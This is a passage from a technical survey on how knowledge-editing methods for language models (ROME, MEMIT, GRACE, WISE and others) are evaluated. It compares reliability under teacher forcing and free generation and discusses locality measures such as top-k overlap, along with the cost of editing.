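where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Generality uses the same formula with rephrased prompts. No other candidate counts, so the model may prefer a third answer to both. This measure is still in use, for example in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026).

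Teacher forcing compares the new answer with everything else the model could write. The tester feeds in the prompt followed by the correct answer, and the model predicts each token $y_j$ of that answer from the correct tokens before it. The score is the share of the answer's $L$ tokens that the model ranks first:

$$\frac1L\sum_{j=1}^{L}\mathbf 1\big[y_j=\arg\max_v\,p(v\mid x,y_{<j})\big].$$

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the test takes little compute because a single pass through the model gives all these predictions.

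In free generation, the model gets only the prompt and has to build on its own output:

$$\hat y_j=\arg\max_v\,p(v\mid x,\hat y_{<j}).$$

The edit succeeds if $o^*$ appears in the text $\hat y_1\dots\hat y_T$, where $T$ is a limit set by the tester. The strictest measure removes that limit and lets the model write until it stops, at step $S$. A judge $J$, usually another language model, then reads the question $q$, the target and the whole output, and the edit succeeds if

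$$J(q,o^*,\hat y_1\dots\hat y_S)=1 .$$

Suppose an edit should make Andy Burnham prime minister, and the edited model continues "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is" with these invented probabilities:

| First token | Probability | Second token | Probability after the first | Whole name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi | 0.40 | Sunak | 0.99 | 0.396 |
| Andy | 0.30 | Burnham | 0.95 | 0.285 |
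| Keir | 0.20 | Starmer | 0.98 | 0.196 |

The edit passes the probability comparison because 0.285 is more than 0.196. Under teacher forcing, the model gets the first token wrong, since it ranks "Rishi" above "Andy". The tester then supplies "Andy", and the model correctly predicts "Burnham", so the failed edit still scores 50%. In free generation, the model writes "Rishi Sunak" and scores zero. A stronger edit that raised "Andy" to 0.50 would pass all three tests, but it would still fail the strictest test if the model went on to write "Andy Burnham, leader of the Conservative Party".

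Real gaps can be as large as in this example. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues found that one fine-tuning baseline did well on the probability measures after 10,000 edits but could no longer generate usable text. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on new facts scored 95.7% on a ranking test but 19.6% when it had to produce the answers itself.

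### QAEdit

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper from the fine-tuning study described earlier, measures how much the usual test overstates success. Its dataset, QAEdit, combines three established question-answering sets: 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google, 11,313 trivia questions, and 4,326 short factual questions written to be hard for language models. GPT-4 picked out the subject of each question and wrote a rephrasing. One of the 19,249 requests pairs the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" with the answer Horacio Coppola. The answers are true, and for each model the researchers kept only the questions it had got wrong, between 10,213 and 12,715 of them, so each successful edit corrects an error.

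They tested six editors on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, making each edit on a fresh copy of the model. FT-M, MEND, ROME and MEMIT change the model's weights. The other two, GRACE and WISE, leave the original weights alone and store edits in an added memory. The usual test used the bare edit prompt, teacher forcing, and the share of matching tokens. The realistic test added a task instruction, let the model write until it stopped, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the result. These are the reliability scores on QAEdit, in percent:

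| Editor | Llama 2, usual | Llama 2, realistic | Mistral, usual | Mistral, realistic | Llama 3, usual | Llama 3, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 61.1 | 100.0 | 56.2 | 100.0 | 56.0 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 | 90.3 | 54.4 | – | – |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 84.5 | 55.5 | 98.7 | 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 85.0 | 56.3 | 96.7 | 64.9 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 | 99.1 | 1.8 | 99.9 | 1.8 |
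| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 | 97.9 | 2.4 | 91.0 | 12.1 |

The paper's main comparison is between about 96% on the usual test and 38.5% on the realistic one. The lower figure is the average for Llama 2 alone, but the average over all three models is nearly the same, at 38.9%. The averages also depend on which editors are included. Without GRACE and WISE, the realistic average for Llama 2 would be 52%, still far below the result on the usual test.

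The new questions are not the main reason for the fall, because the same editors also do much worse on the old datasets once the test changes. Average reliability dropped from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. Average generality on QAEdit fell from 77.9% to 35.1%.

The realistic test sometimes gives higher scores than teacher forcing. On CounterFact's paraphrases, ROME's score on Llama 3 rose from 42.2% to 49.1%, and the scores of FT-M and MEMIT also rose. This may be because teacher forcing requires the new object to come immediately after the prompt, while a judge can accept it a few words later.

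### Where ROME loses 43 points

To find the causes, Yang and colleagues took 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama 3 8B and changed one part of the test at a time. Each row of this table keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Test, with reliability in percent | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Task instruction added | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
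| Free generation | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Model as judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

The instruction only puts "Please answer the question:" before the question and marks where the answer should begin. Even so, it changes the vectors inside the model, and an editor has fitted its change to the vectors that the bare prompt produces. ROME loses only 5.5 points, probably because it averages its key over several random opening texts, which makes it somewhat tolerant of different beginnings.

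ROME's score drops another 7.9 points in free generation. The usual explanation, which is correct, is that a wrong token now stays in the text and leads to more errors, whereas teacher forcing replaces it with the right one. This affects only answers that already contain a mistake. If the model ranks every token of the answer first under teacher forcing, it will write the same tokens in free generation, because its own text matches the correct text at every step. FT-M, for example, scored 100% with the bare prompt both under teacher forcing and in free generation.

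Teacher forcing therefore inflates scores by giving partial credit, and so does the token-matching score that Yang and colleagues replaced in the next step. If the target is "April 1st" and the model writes "April 2nd", token matching gives credit for "April", while a judge marks the answer wrong. Replacing token matching with a judge lowered ROME's score from 85.1% to 78.3%. A tester who wants to keep the single pass, which takes little compute, could remove most of this inflation by counting an edit as successful only if every token is right.

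That would not help with the last step, which causes by far the largest drop. In the earlier steps, the tester cut off each answer at the length of the target. When the model decided for itself when to stop, ROME fell from 78.3% to 55.6%, so this change accounts for more than half of its total loss. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then repeated his name over and over. Another answer began with the correct "April 1st" and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". This is probably because these editors optimise only the tokens of the new answer, so nothing in the edit teaches the model to stop there. The instruction helps with this. Without it, ROME's score fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when the model decided when to stop, and FT-M's fell from 100% to 20.2%.

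These cases may not all be failed edits. A false statement after the right answer misleads the user, but a repeated name is more of a formatting fault, and an operator could remove it by cutting the output short. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) points out that most targets in editing datasets have fewer than five tokens, while evaluations often let the model write up to 512. The 78.3% figure is the better estimate of how often ROME gets the answer itself right, and the 55.6% figure is the better estimate of how often the whole reply is fit to show a user.

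The table's exact figures also need some caution, because its score for ROME differs by 13 points from the 69.1% ROME scored on the same model in the main experiment. That gap is too large for chance to explain in a sample of 3,000. The table is a more reliable guide to which changes matter than to how much each one matters.

### Why GRACE and WISE fall furthest

GRACE keeps a codebook of the hidden states that earlier edit prompts produced, each with a replacement value. When a new input's hidden state is close enough to a stored one, GRACE substitutes the replacement value. Otherwise, the model runs as before. This works almost perfectly when the test prompt is identical to the edit prompt. However, adding an instruction to the prompt changes the hidden state, so GRACE often finds no match and the model answers as it would have without the edit.

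GRACE still scores 41.2% with the instruction, probably because the tester supplies the correct preceding tokens (teacher forcing) rather than because the edits partly work. Unedited models also get many tokens right with this help. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) reports that an unedited Llama 3.1 8B scores 33.1% on zsRE's new answers under teacher forcing. In free generation, without this help, GRACE drops to 3.6%.

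WISE stores edits in a second set of weights, and a router selects either these or the original weights for each query. The instruction lowers its score by only 7 points, far less than it lowers GRACE's, but the score then falls from 48.2% to 10.8% when the model controls where its answer ends. Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse of both editors mainly to false material after a correct answer. Their table supports this for WISE, but GRACE had already fallen to 0.3% before the model controlled where its answer ended, so its main problem is that it fails to recognise the question.

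### How practice has responded

Some papers from 2026 have made free generation a core measure. Jung and colleagues report every reliability, generality and locality score under both teacher forcing and free generation. After a long series of edits to Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit's reliability was 91.2% under teacher forcing and 60.4% in free generation. On Qwen2.5 7B, the scores were 98.6% and 20.1%.

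Not all of that gap comes from teacher forcing, because the free-generation test also puts the question into the model's chat format, while the edits use plain unfinished sentences. AlphaEdit's generality on Qwen2.5 7B was 38.9% in free generation, slightly higher than under teacher forcing (36.9%) and almost twice its free-generation reliability. A rephrasing written as a question seems to suit the chat format better than the original edit prompt does. The free-generation test is also more lenient than the realistic test on QAEdit, since the new answer only has to appear somewhere in the first 16 tokens.

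*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also scores reliability, generality and locality from generated text. This works both for models that fill in masked positions in any order and for ordinary models that write from left to right, and the paper covers both. The test records whether the new object appears and whether the old one still does. However, it limits the output to the length of the longer object, so it cannot detect errors that follow a correct answer.

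*KLOD* keeps teacher forcing as its main measure and adds a free-generation check on 500 CounterFact cases, after 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. The generated answer, up to the first full stop or line break, has to match the target exactly, apart from small differences such as capitalization. LocFT-BF scored 99.8% on both measures. AlphaEdit scored 80.3% under teacher forcing and 66.6% in the check. Partial credit for answers with only some correct tokens would produce a gap like AlphaEdit's, and no gap for an editor that gets every token right. A small check like this is enough to show whether a teacher-forced score can be trusted.

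*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* argues that none of these tests is sufficient. They examine only the text a model produces, so they cannot show whether the new fact has replaced the old one inside the model or is only masking it. An operator who cares only about answers may not mind, but an old fact that remains in the model could reappear under other conditions.

### When other text comes first

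The old answer comes back when the right words precede the question, as in the earlier example of Tim Cook and the iPhone. Park and colleagues built a dataset called CHED to study this. They took 21,782 facts from CounterFact and used Wikidata to find words connected with the subject, the old object and the new object. They then had GPT-4o mini write short sentences using these words. For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport to soccer, one sentence is about Magic Johnson and another is about FIBA, the basketball federation.

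Their test is strict. The new object must appear within 50 tokens, and the old object must not appear at all. These are the success rates on Llama 3 8B after each editor had made 1,000 edits, in percent:

| Preceding sentence | Unedited model | FT-M | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 73.7 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Mentions the subject | 1.1 | 69.4 | 86.4 | 89.0 |
| Mentions a word related to the old object | 0.9 | 63.7 | 72.7 | 83.1 |
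| Mentions the old object | 0.4 | 67.0 | 46.4 | 55.4 |
| Mentions the new object | 40.1 | 69.6 | 93.6 | 95.1 |

MEMIT loses almost half its successes when the preceding sentence names the old object. Some of these failures may be harmless, because a model that writes "Jordan left basketball to play soccer" fails the test even though the edit worked. In the bottom row, the unedited model passes 40.1% of the time just by repeating the new object from the preceding sentence, so a high score there is weak evidence for any editor.

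The success rate also depends on who supplies the sentence. In a variant of the test with only 10 tokens of output, MEMIT succeeded 86.5% of the time when a sentence with a word related to the old object came directly before the prompt, but 73.9% when the same sentence came from the user in a chat. With random words in place of the related ones, the chat figure was 85.2%, so the choice of words causes most of the drop. This is a problem for chatbots, since users often ask several related questions in a row.

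CoRE is Park and colleagues' own editor, a modification of MEMIT. While searching for the new value, it puts texts containing the subject, the old object and the new object in front of the edit prompt. It also adds a penalty for differences between the resulting hidden states $h_i^\ell$:

$$\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal L|\,D}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal L}\sum_{i<j}\lVert h_i^\ell-h_j^\ell\rVert^2,$$

where $i$ and $j$ run over the preceding texts, $\mathcal L$ is a set of layers, $D$ is the number of entries in a hidden state and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This pushes the edit to work in the same way whatever comes first. It recovers 10.4 points when the sentence contains a related word and 9 when it names the old object, where CoRE still fails in nearly half the cases.

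### Errors the model really makes

Llama 2 7B, like GPT-2 XL, gives some of zsRE's answers before any edit. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the unedited model scored 37.5% on zsRE and 47.4% and 61.4% on two other editing datasets. To build their own dataset, HalluEditBench, they collected 143,557 facts from Wikidata on 26 topics, removed those with more than one correct answer, and turned the rest into questions. For each of three models, they kept the questions it answered wrongly (between 12,619 and 14,366) and sampled about 2,000 of them, so every model starts at 0% on reliability.

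FT-M, which had scored nearly 100% on all three older datasets, corrected only about 60% of these errors on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. That is close to its 61.1% and 56.2% in the realistic test on QAEdit, although the two studies used different questions and slightly different models. MEMIT also did much worse on these errors than on the older datasets.

GRACE, on the other hand, had the highest reliability of the seven editors in HalluEditBench. This is compatible with its near-zero score on QAEdit, because Huang and colleagues measured reliability with the same questions that had revealed the errors, which suits an editor that depends on recognising the prompt. That dependence showed in their generality test, where GRACE did clearly worse than the unedited model on rephrased, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions.

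The unedited models scored above zero on generality, because a model that gets one wording of a question wrong may get another right. An editor's generality score therefore has to be compared with the score before editing. By that standard, every editor that stores the fact in the model or in an added memory improved generality only slightly or made it worse. Only putting the new fact into the prompt clearly improved it.

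Huang and colleagues also tested whether a model keeps an edited fact when challenged. After the model had answered, they told it that its answer was wrong, for up to ten turns, and counted how often it kept giving the new fact. On Llama 2 7B, every editor's score dropped sharply. On Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the scores for ROME and MEMIT barely changed. Edits made with GRACE, or by putting the new fact in the prompt, were easily reversed, although these two methods had the highest reliability scores.

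## Testing whether anything else changed

An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris should not change the model's answer to a question about who acted in a film. To check this, a tester can compare the edited model's answer with the correct answer, or with the answer the model gave before the edit. Papers call both comparisons locality, but they can give opposite results.

### Still correct, or still the same?

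One control question in zsRE is who played Desmond Doss's father in the film *Hacksaw Ridge*. The reference answer is Hugo Weaving. With invented wrong answers, an edit could have these effects:

| Answer before | Answer after | Correct after the edit? | Same as before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo Weaving | Hugo Weaving | yes | yes |
| Hugo Weaving | Mel Gibson | no | no |
| Sam Neill | Mel Gibson | no | no |
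| Sam Neill | Hugo Weaving | yes | no |

If a model answers an unrelated question wrongly before an edit, switching to a different wrong answer does not change its accuracy, and switching to the correct answer raises it. Comparing its answers before and after the edit counts both changes as side effects.

The most direct measure of sameness is the unchanged-answer rate over a control set $X_c$:

$$\frac1{|X_c|}\sum_{x\in X_c}\mathbf 1\big[f(x,\hat\theta)=f(x,\theta)\big].$$

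This is one minus the rate of changed predictions that Sinitsin and colleagues wanted to minimise. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the side effects of editing, defines locality in the same way.

Accuracy on unrelated facts uses a reference answer $o_x$ from the dataset instead:

$$\frac1{|X_c|}\sum_{x\in X_c}\mathbf 1\big[\arg\max_o P_{\hat\theta}(o\mid x)=o_x\big].$$

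This formula doesn't include the unedited model, so the score means little without the unedited model's score for comparison. Papers still use the formula, for example *MuEdit* (November 2026).

Drawdown does involve the old model, but it compares only totals. For $N$ separate edits, Sinitsin and colleagues define it as

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big|\mathrm{err}(\hat\theta_i)-\mathrm{err}(\theta)\big|,$$

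where $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the test set that the model gets wrong. An edit that breaks 100 correct answers and repairs 100 wrong ones has a drawdown of zero. Mitchell and colleagues use the same word for a fall in accuracy or a rise in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. They define locality by KL divergence, a measure of sameness, but then report drawdown in their results.

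CounterFact's neighbourhood score is different again. For each similar subject, it compares the probabilities of the old object $o^c$, which is still correct there, and the edit's new object $o^*$:

$$\frac1{|X_c|}\sum_{x\in X_c}\mathbf 1\big[P_{\hat\theta}(o^c\mid x)>P_{\hat\theta}(o^*\mid x)\big].$$

Suppose an edit moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, and the tester asks where the broadcaster TRT Haber has its headquarters. These probabilities are invented:

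| Next word | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ankara | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| Istanbul | 0.250 | 0.700 |
| Glasgow | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Anything else | 0.149 | 0.180 |

The model now answers "Istanbul", a new error. This still passes on the neighbourhood score, because the model gives Ankara a higher probability than Glasgow. The KL divergence, treating "anything else" as a single outcome, is about 0.79, a very large change.

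### Random questions and similar subjects

The choice of control questions matters at least as much as the formula. When Sinitsin and colleagues edited an ordinary image classifier, most of the damage was to images from the edited image's original class. A random sample contains few such images, so its average understates the damage to that class. This helps explain why zsRE's random control questions barely distinguish good editors from bad ones.

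Unlike general exams, CounterFact tests facts close to the edited one, since its neighbours share that fact's relation and old object. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) edited Llama 3 8B and tested it with control questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Most of the edited models scored about the same as the unedited model. The differences were much clearer on control questions written to detect unintended changes.

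*UniEdit* (2025) sorts its control questions by how much they overlap with the edit. Some share neither the subject nor the relation, some ask for other facts about the edited subject, and others overlap in more than one way. The edit should not change the model's response to any of them. Testing the levels separately is useful because an editor can do well on one and very badly on another.

### CounterFact+

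Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues gave the first clear warning about this in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023). They used ROME to make a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 place the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre first, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Related words such as "Vatican" became more probable too. They called such edits "loud facts".

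CounterFact's control questions, called neighbourhood prompts, never mention the edited subject, so they can't detect an edit that changes other answers only when that subject is mentioned. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues built CounterFact+ by adding the edit itself to the start of each neighbourhood prompt. If the edit changes the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the model should still answer "French".

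They made one edit at a time and calculated the neighbourhood score on both sets of prompts, in percent:

| Editor | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact+ | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-J, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 52 | 83 | 63 |
| Fine-tuning with weight limit | 71 | 38 | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 76 | 14 | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 77 | 32 | 82 | 40 |

Even the unedited models score much lower on CounterFact+, probably because a model tends to repeat words it has just read. Each edited model should therefore be compared with the unedited model on the same prompts. On GPT-J, ROME lowers the score by 4 points on CounterFact and 30 on CounterFact+. MEMIT lowers it by 1 and 23 points, and fine-tuning with a weight limit lowers it by 4 and 9.

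This reverses the ranking, but it doesn't make fine-tuning the better editing method. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues point out that fine-tuning does much worse on paraphrases, and an edit that hardly carries over to other wordings is less likely to spread to other subjects.

Another measure is the KL divergence between the next-token distributions of the edited and unedited models. From CounterFact to CounterFact+, it rose about fivefold for ROME on GPT-J and elevenfold for MEMIT, but only 1.6-fold for fine-tuning. Only these ratios are usable, because the absolute values, such as 0.000018 for ROME, are far too small for a model whose preferences had changed this much. The code probably averaged over the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary instead of summing over them. KL figures from different papers may not be on the same scale.

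A chat can produce almost the same test as CounterFact+, even though few users state a fact and then ask about a similar subject. The model's own earlier answers are part of the prompt, so a user only has to ask where the Louvre is and then where the Prado is. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues did not test dialogue, or models with several edits at once.

### Other facts about the edited subject

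Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, repeated this test on 1,683 facts and added questions about the edited subject. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, for example, the model has to complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is". These are the percentages of prompts on which the correct answer stayed more probable than the edit's new object:

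| Model and editor | Similar subjects | Similar subjects, edit mentioned first | Other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, none | 82.4 | 62.0 | 79.7 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 80.3 | 30.4 | 11.9 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 81.4 | 38.0 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, none | 87.2 | 64.3 | 92.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 82.2 | 52.2 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 82.5 | 30.6 | 17.4 |

A single edit with either editor badly damages the model's answers about the subject's other facts, though both editors look nearly harmless on the usual test. The model often gives the new object whatever the question is, even answering "New York" when asked for the tower's colour. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the new object had an average probability of 48.4% on these questions, and the correct answer 3.3%.

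Wang and colleagues traced much of this to attention. After an edit, some attention heads at the last token of the prompt give far too much weight to the edited subject. When they restored the unedited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers, the probability of the wrong answer fell by 54% in one of the two harder tests and by 90% in the other. This fits ROME's design, which protects only one other prompt about the subject, of the form "Eiffel Tower is a".

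Hsueh and colleagues list a much higher score for ROME on GPT-J for other facts about the subject, 78.9% compared with 11.9% here. The editor and the model are the same, so the difference probably comes from the questions and how they were scored. A locality score for "other facts about the subject" is therefore hard to interpret without seeing some of the prompts.

### Reference answers the model never gave

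Neighbourhood scores and accuracy both need a reference answer. In January 2026, Liu, Xu and colleagues argued in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that locality tests should not use one. They sampled 2,000 control questions from zsRE and had Llama 3 8B answer them before any editing. GPT-5 nano judged that only 33% of its answers agreed with the reference answers, compared with 51% on CounterFact.

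They then scored the same unedited model separately on the questions where it agreed with the reference and those where it did not. The usual score is teacher-forced token accuracy on zsRE and the neighbourhood score on CounterFact. All figures are percentages:

| Control questions | Share of sample | Exact reference answer | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, model agrees | 33 | 0.5 | 40.6 |
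| zsRE, model disagrees | 67 | 0.0 | 37.6 |
| CounterFact, model agrees | 51 | 35.7 | 97.6 |
| CounterFact, model disagrees | 49 | 0.0 | 81.2 |

On zsRE, the usual score is only 3 points higher for facts the model knows than for facts it doesn't, so an edit could erase much of what the model knows without lowering the score much. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer doesn't solve this, because the model almost never words its answer that way. For example, it may write "MIT" where the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

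Teacher-forced accuracy, the usual score, stays high on unknown facts partly because the first token of an answer often makes the rest predictable. After "Massachusetts", the tokens "Institute of Technology" are probable whatever the question was, so the model can get them right even if it doesn't know where a person works. Such predictable tokens also affect the comparison between two long answers.

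### Ten thousand times less protection

The second experiment in the paper tested how much the scores change when an editor protects old facts less. MEMIT sets the strength of this protection with $\lambda$, a multiplier on the covariance of old keys that is normally 15,000. Liu and colleagues put 2,000 facts into Llama 3 8B in one batch at each of five values of $\lambda$, from 1.5 million down to 150. At layer 4, the average disturbance to the stored keys grew about 2,900-fold over this range.

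| $\lambda$ | Neighbourhood score, CounterFact | KL divergence, CounterFact | Same top token, CounterFact | Token accuracy, zsRE | Same top token, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 38.5 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 | 42.2 | 56.0 |
| 15,000 | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 0.539 | 74.3 | 43.1 | 38.4 |
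| 150 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

On CounterFact, the neighbourhood score fell by only 2.6 points, from 89.7% to 87.1%, while agreement on the top next token fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. Most of the fall in agreement had already happened at the normal setting, $\lambda=15{,}000$. At that setting, the most probable next token changed for nearly a quarter of the control prompts, even though the neighbourhood score was only 1.6 points below the unedited model's, which on its own looks like almost perfect locality.

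The neighbourhood score hardly moves because a control prompt fails only when one particular wrong answer, the new object, becomes more probable than the correct one. As in the TRT Haber example, probability can move to any third answer without affecting the score. Each prompt also counts only as a pass or a failure, so a prompt still passes if the correct answer drops from 90% to 30% and the new object is at 5%.

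The old score is even more misleading on zsRE, where every edited model scored above the unedited one, even when agreement on the top token had fallen to 29.4%. The edits may have taught the model to answer in the dataset's short style. The share of exact reference answers also rose, from 0.2% before editing to 5.2% at the normal setting.

### What top-k overlap measures

The "same top token" columns are one case of the score that Liu and colleagues propose. Let $S_k(q,\theta)$ be the set of the $k$ most probable next tokens after the question $q$. The top-k overlap is

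$$\frac{|S_k(q,\theta)\cap S_k(q,\hat\theta)|}{k}.$$

For example, the five most probable tokens might be "Ankara", "Istanbul", "the", "Turkey" and "a" before an edit, and "Istanbul", "Ankara", "Turkey", "the" and "Glasgow" after it. Four of the five tokens are in both sets, so the top-5 overlap is 80%. The top-1 overlap is zero, because the most probable token has changed.

With $k=1$, this is the unchanged-answer rate from 2020, applied to a single token. Larger values of $k$ also detect changes among less probable candidates but ignore the order within the set, so it makes sense to report more than one value of $k$. The result is a percentage, which is easier to interpret than KL divergence, and computing it requires no reference answers.

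Liu and colleagues describe the old scores as only weakly correlated with the strength of protection. That is true of exact-match accuracy on CounterFact, but the neighbourhood score does better. It correctly orders 14 of the 15 possible pairs among the six rows, misordering only the unedited model and the most strongly protected one. Its main weakness on Llama 3 8B is that the differences are too small to notice. They are larger on other models. Over the same range of $\lambda$, the neighbourhood score fell from 85.5% to 68.5% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 77.8% to 68.4% on GPT-2 XL, though top-1 overlap fell about twice as far on Qwen and four times as far on GPT-2 XL.

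Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the new score uses only the token position right after the question, so it leaves out the rest of the answer and doesn't account for other valid ways to continue. This could exaggerate the damage on zsRE, because the top token can change even when the fact has not, for example if the model used to begin its reply with "The actor" and now begins with "Hugo".

They also acknowledge that the strength of protection does not by itself determine locality, although they use it as their yardstick. Because this setting controls how much the model changes, a measure of change was bound to track it. The experiment is good evidence that top-k overlap is sensitive, but it doesn't show how many of the changes a user would notice or mind.

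Other researchers have begun to use it. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* reports top-k overlap and KL divergence alongside the older scores, for 200 edit requests from each dataset. MEMIT's top-1 overlap on Llama 3 8B was 77.4% on CounterFact and 45.1% on zsRE, very close to Liu and colleagues' figures. The paper's own method, JNO, scored 83.6% and 76.8%. Part of its lead comes from rejecting some edits, and without that step it scored 80.5% and 67.4%.

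### A usable test set

A good set of control questions covers several kinds of overlap with the edit. For the Space Needle's move to Paris, it could look like this:

| Control questions | Example |
|---|---|
| Unrelated facts | Who played Desmond Doss's father in *Hacksaw Ridge*? |
| Similar subjects with the same old answer | Which city is Pike Place Market in? |
| Same relation, different answer | Which city is the CN Tower in? |
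| Other facts about the edited subject | How tall is the Space Needle? |
| Facts about the new object | Which river flows through Paris? |
| Similar subjects after the edit sentence | The Space Needle is in Paris. Which city is Pike Place Market in? |

The CN Tower question tests for errors like MEND's, which caused the model to name Opel as the manufacturer of Ford and Volkswagen cars. CounterFact's neighbours all share the old answer, so they don't cover cars with different makers. Questions whose answers should or might change belong in a separate list.

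Before the edit, the tester should run every prompt through the model, including the prompts that begin with the edit sentence, and save the full answers and next-token probabilities. The runs before and after the edit should always pick the most probable token, because with random sampling even the unedited model would sometimes give different answers to the same prompt.

The main score should be the share of full answers that keep the same meaning after the edit, as judged by a person or another model. This score isn't limited to one token and doesn't penalise a change of wording. Top-1 and top-10 overlap and KL divergence take little extra work and can reveal a shift before the answers change.

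Accuracy is still worth reporting if the tester counts broken and repaired answers separately. If the unedited model got 120 of 200 questions right, and the edited model gets 12 of those wrong but 12 others right, overall accuracy is still 60%, even though the edit broke 10% of the answers that had been correct.

Each group of questions needs its own score, because an average over all six could hide a collapse in one. The test also has to use the model the operator intends to deploy. In tests by Huang and colleagues, fine-tuning with a weight limit scored around 60% on locality for business facts with Llama 2 7B but almost 0% with Mistral 7B.

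Small samples can't support claims of perfect locality. If none of 200 independent control answers changes, then at the 95% confidence level the true rate of change could still be as high as about 1.5%. For a model that answers a million questions a day, that would be about 15,000 changed answers a day.

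## Counting the cost of an edit

Efficiency covers several costs, and an editor can be cheap in one and expensive in another. The operator may have to prepare before the first edit, wait for each edit, own a GPU with enough memory, and accept extra work on every later query. If preparation takes $P$ seconds, each edit takes $t$ seconds and each query takes $q$ seconds longer than before, then $n$ edits and $m$ queries cost

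$$T=P+nt+mq .$$

Memory stays out of the formula because it acts as a threshold: the job either fits on the GPU or it doesn't. The main families of editors put their costs in different places:

| Editor | Preparation | Each edit | Each later query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | none | several gradient steps | nothing extra |
| Editable Training | further training of the model | a few gradient steps | almost nothing extra |
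| MEND | training the editor | one gradient, transformed once | nothing extra |
| ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit | key statistics from Wikipedia | 20 to 25 gradient steps, then an equation | nothing extra |
| GRACE, WISE | little | training a memory entry | a search or a routing decision |
| New fact in the prompt | none | writing a sentence | a longer prompt |

### Preparation before the first edit

On CIFAR-10, Editable Training took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, even when edits could change only one block of layers. When Sinitsin and colleagues started from ImageNet classifiers that were already trained, preparing for editing took under 48 hours on one GeForce 1080 Ti, a consumer GPU from 2017. Each edit then took less than 150 milliseconds.

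MEND trains in less than a day on one GPU (an RTX Titan or an A40), even for a model with 11 billion parameters. Mitchell and colleagues found that leaving out either the zero start or the rescaled inputs made training take about ten times longer.

A trained editor also needs example edits to learn from, each with rephrasings and unrelated questions. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, spent about 10 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU, training MALMEN, a successor to MEND that handles large batches. Only zsRE had the training data they needed, so they used the editor trained on zsRE for CounterFact as well. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, generality was 90.1% on zsRE and 46.0% on CounterFact, although CounterFact's measure is more lenient. An operator whose edits look different from the training examples may therefore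 have to collect new examples and train the editor again.

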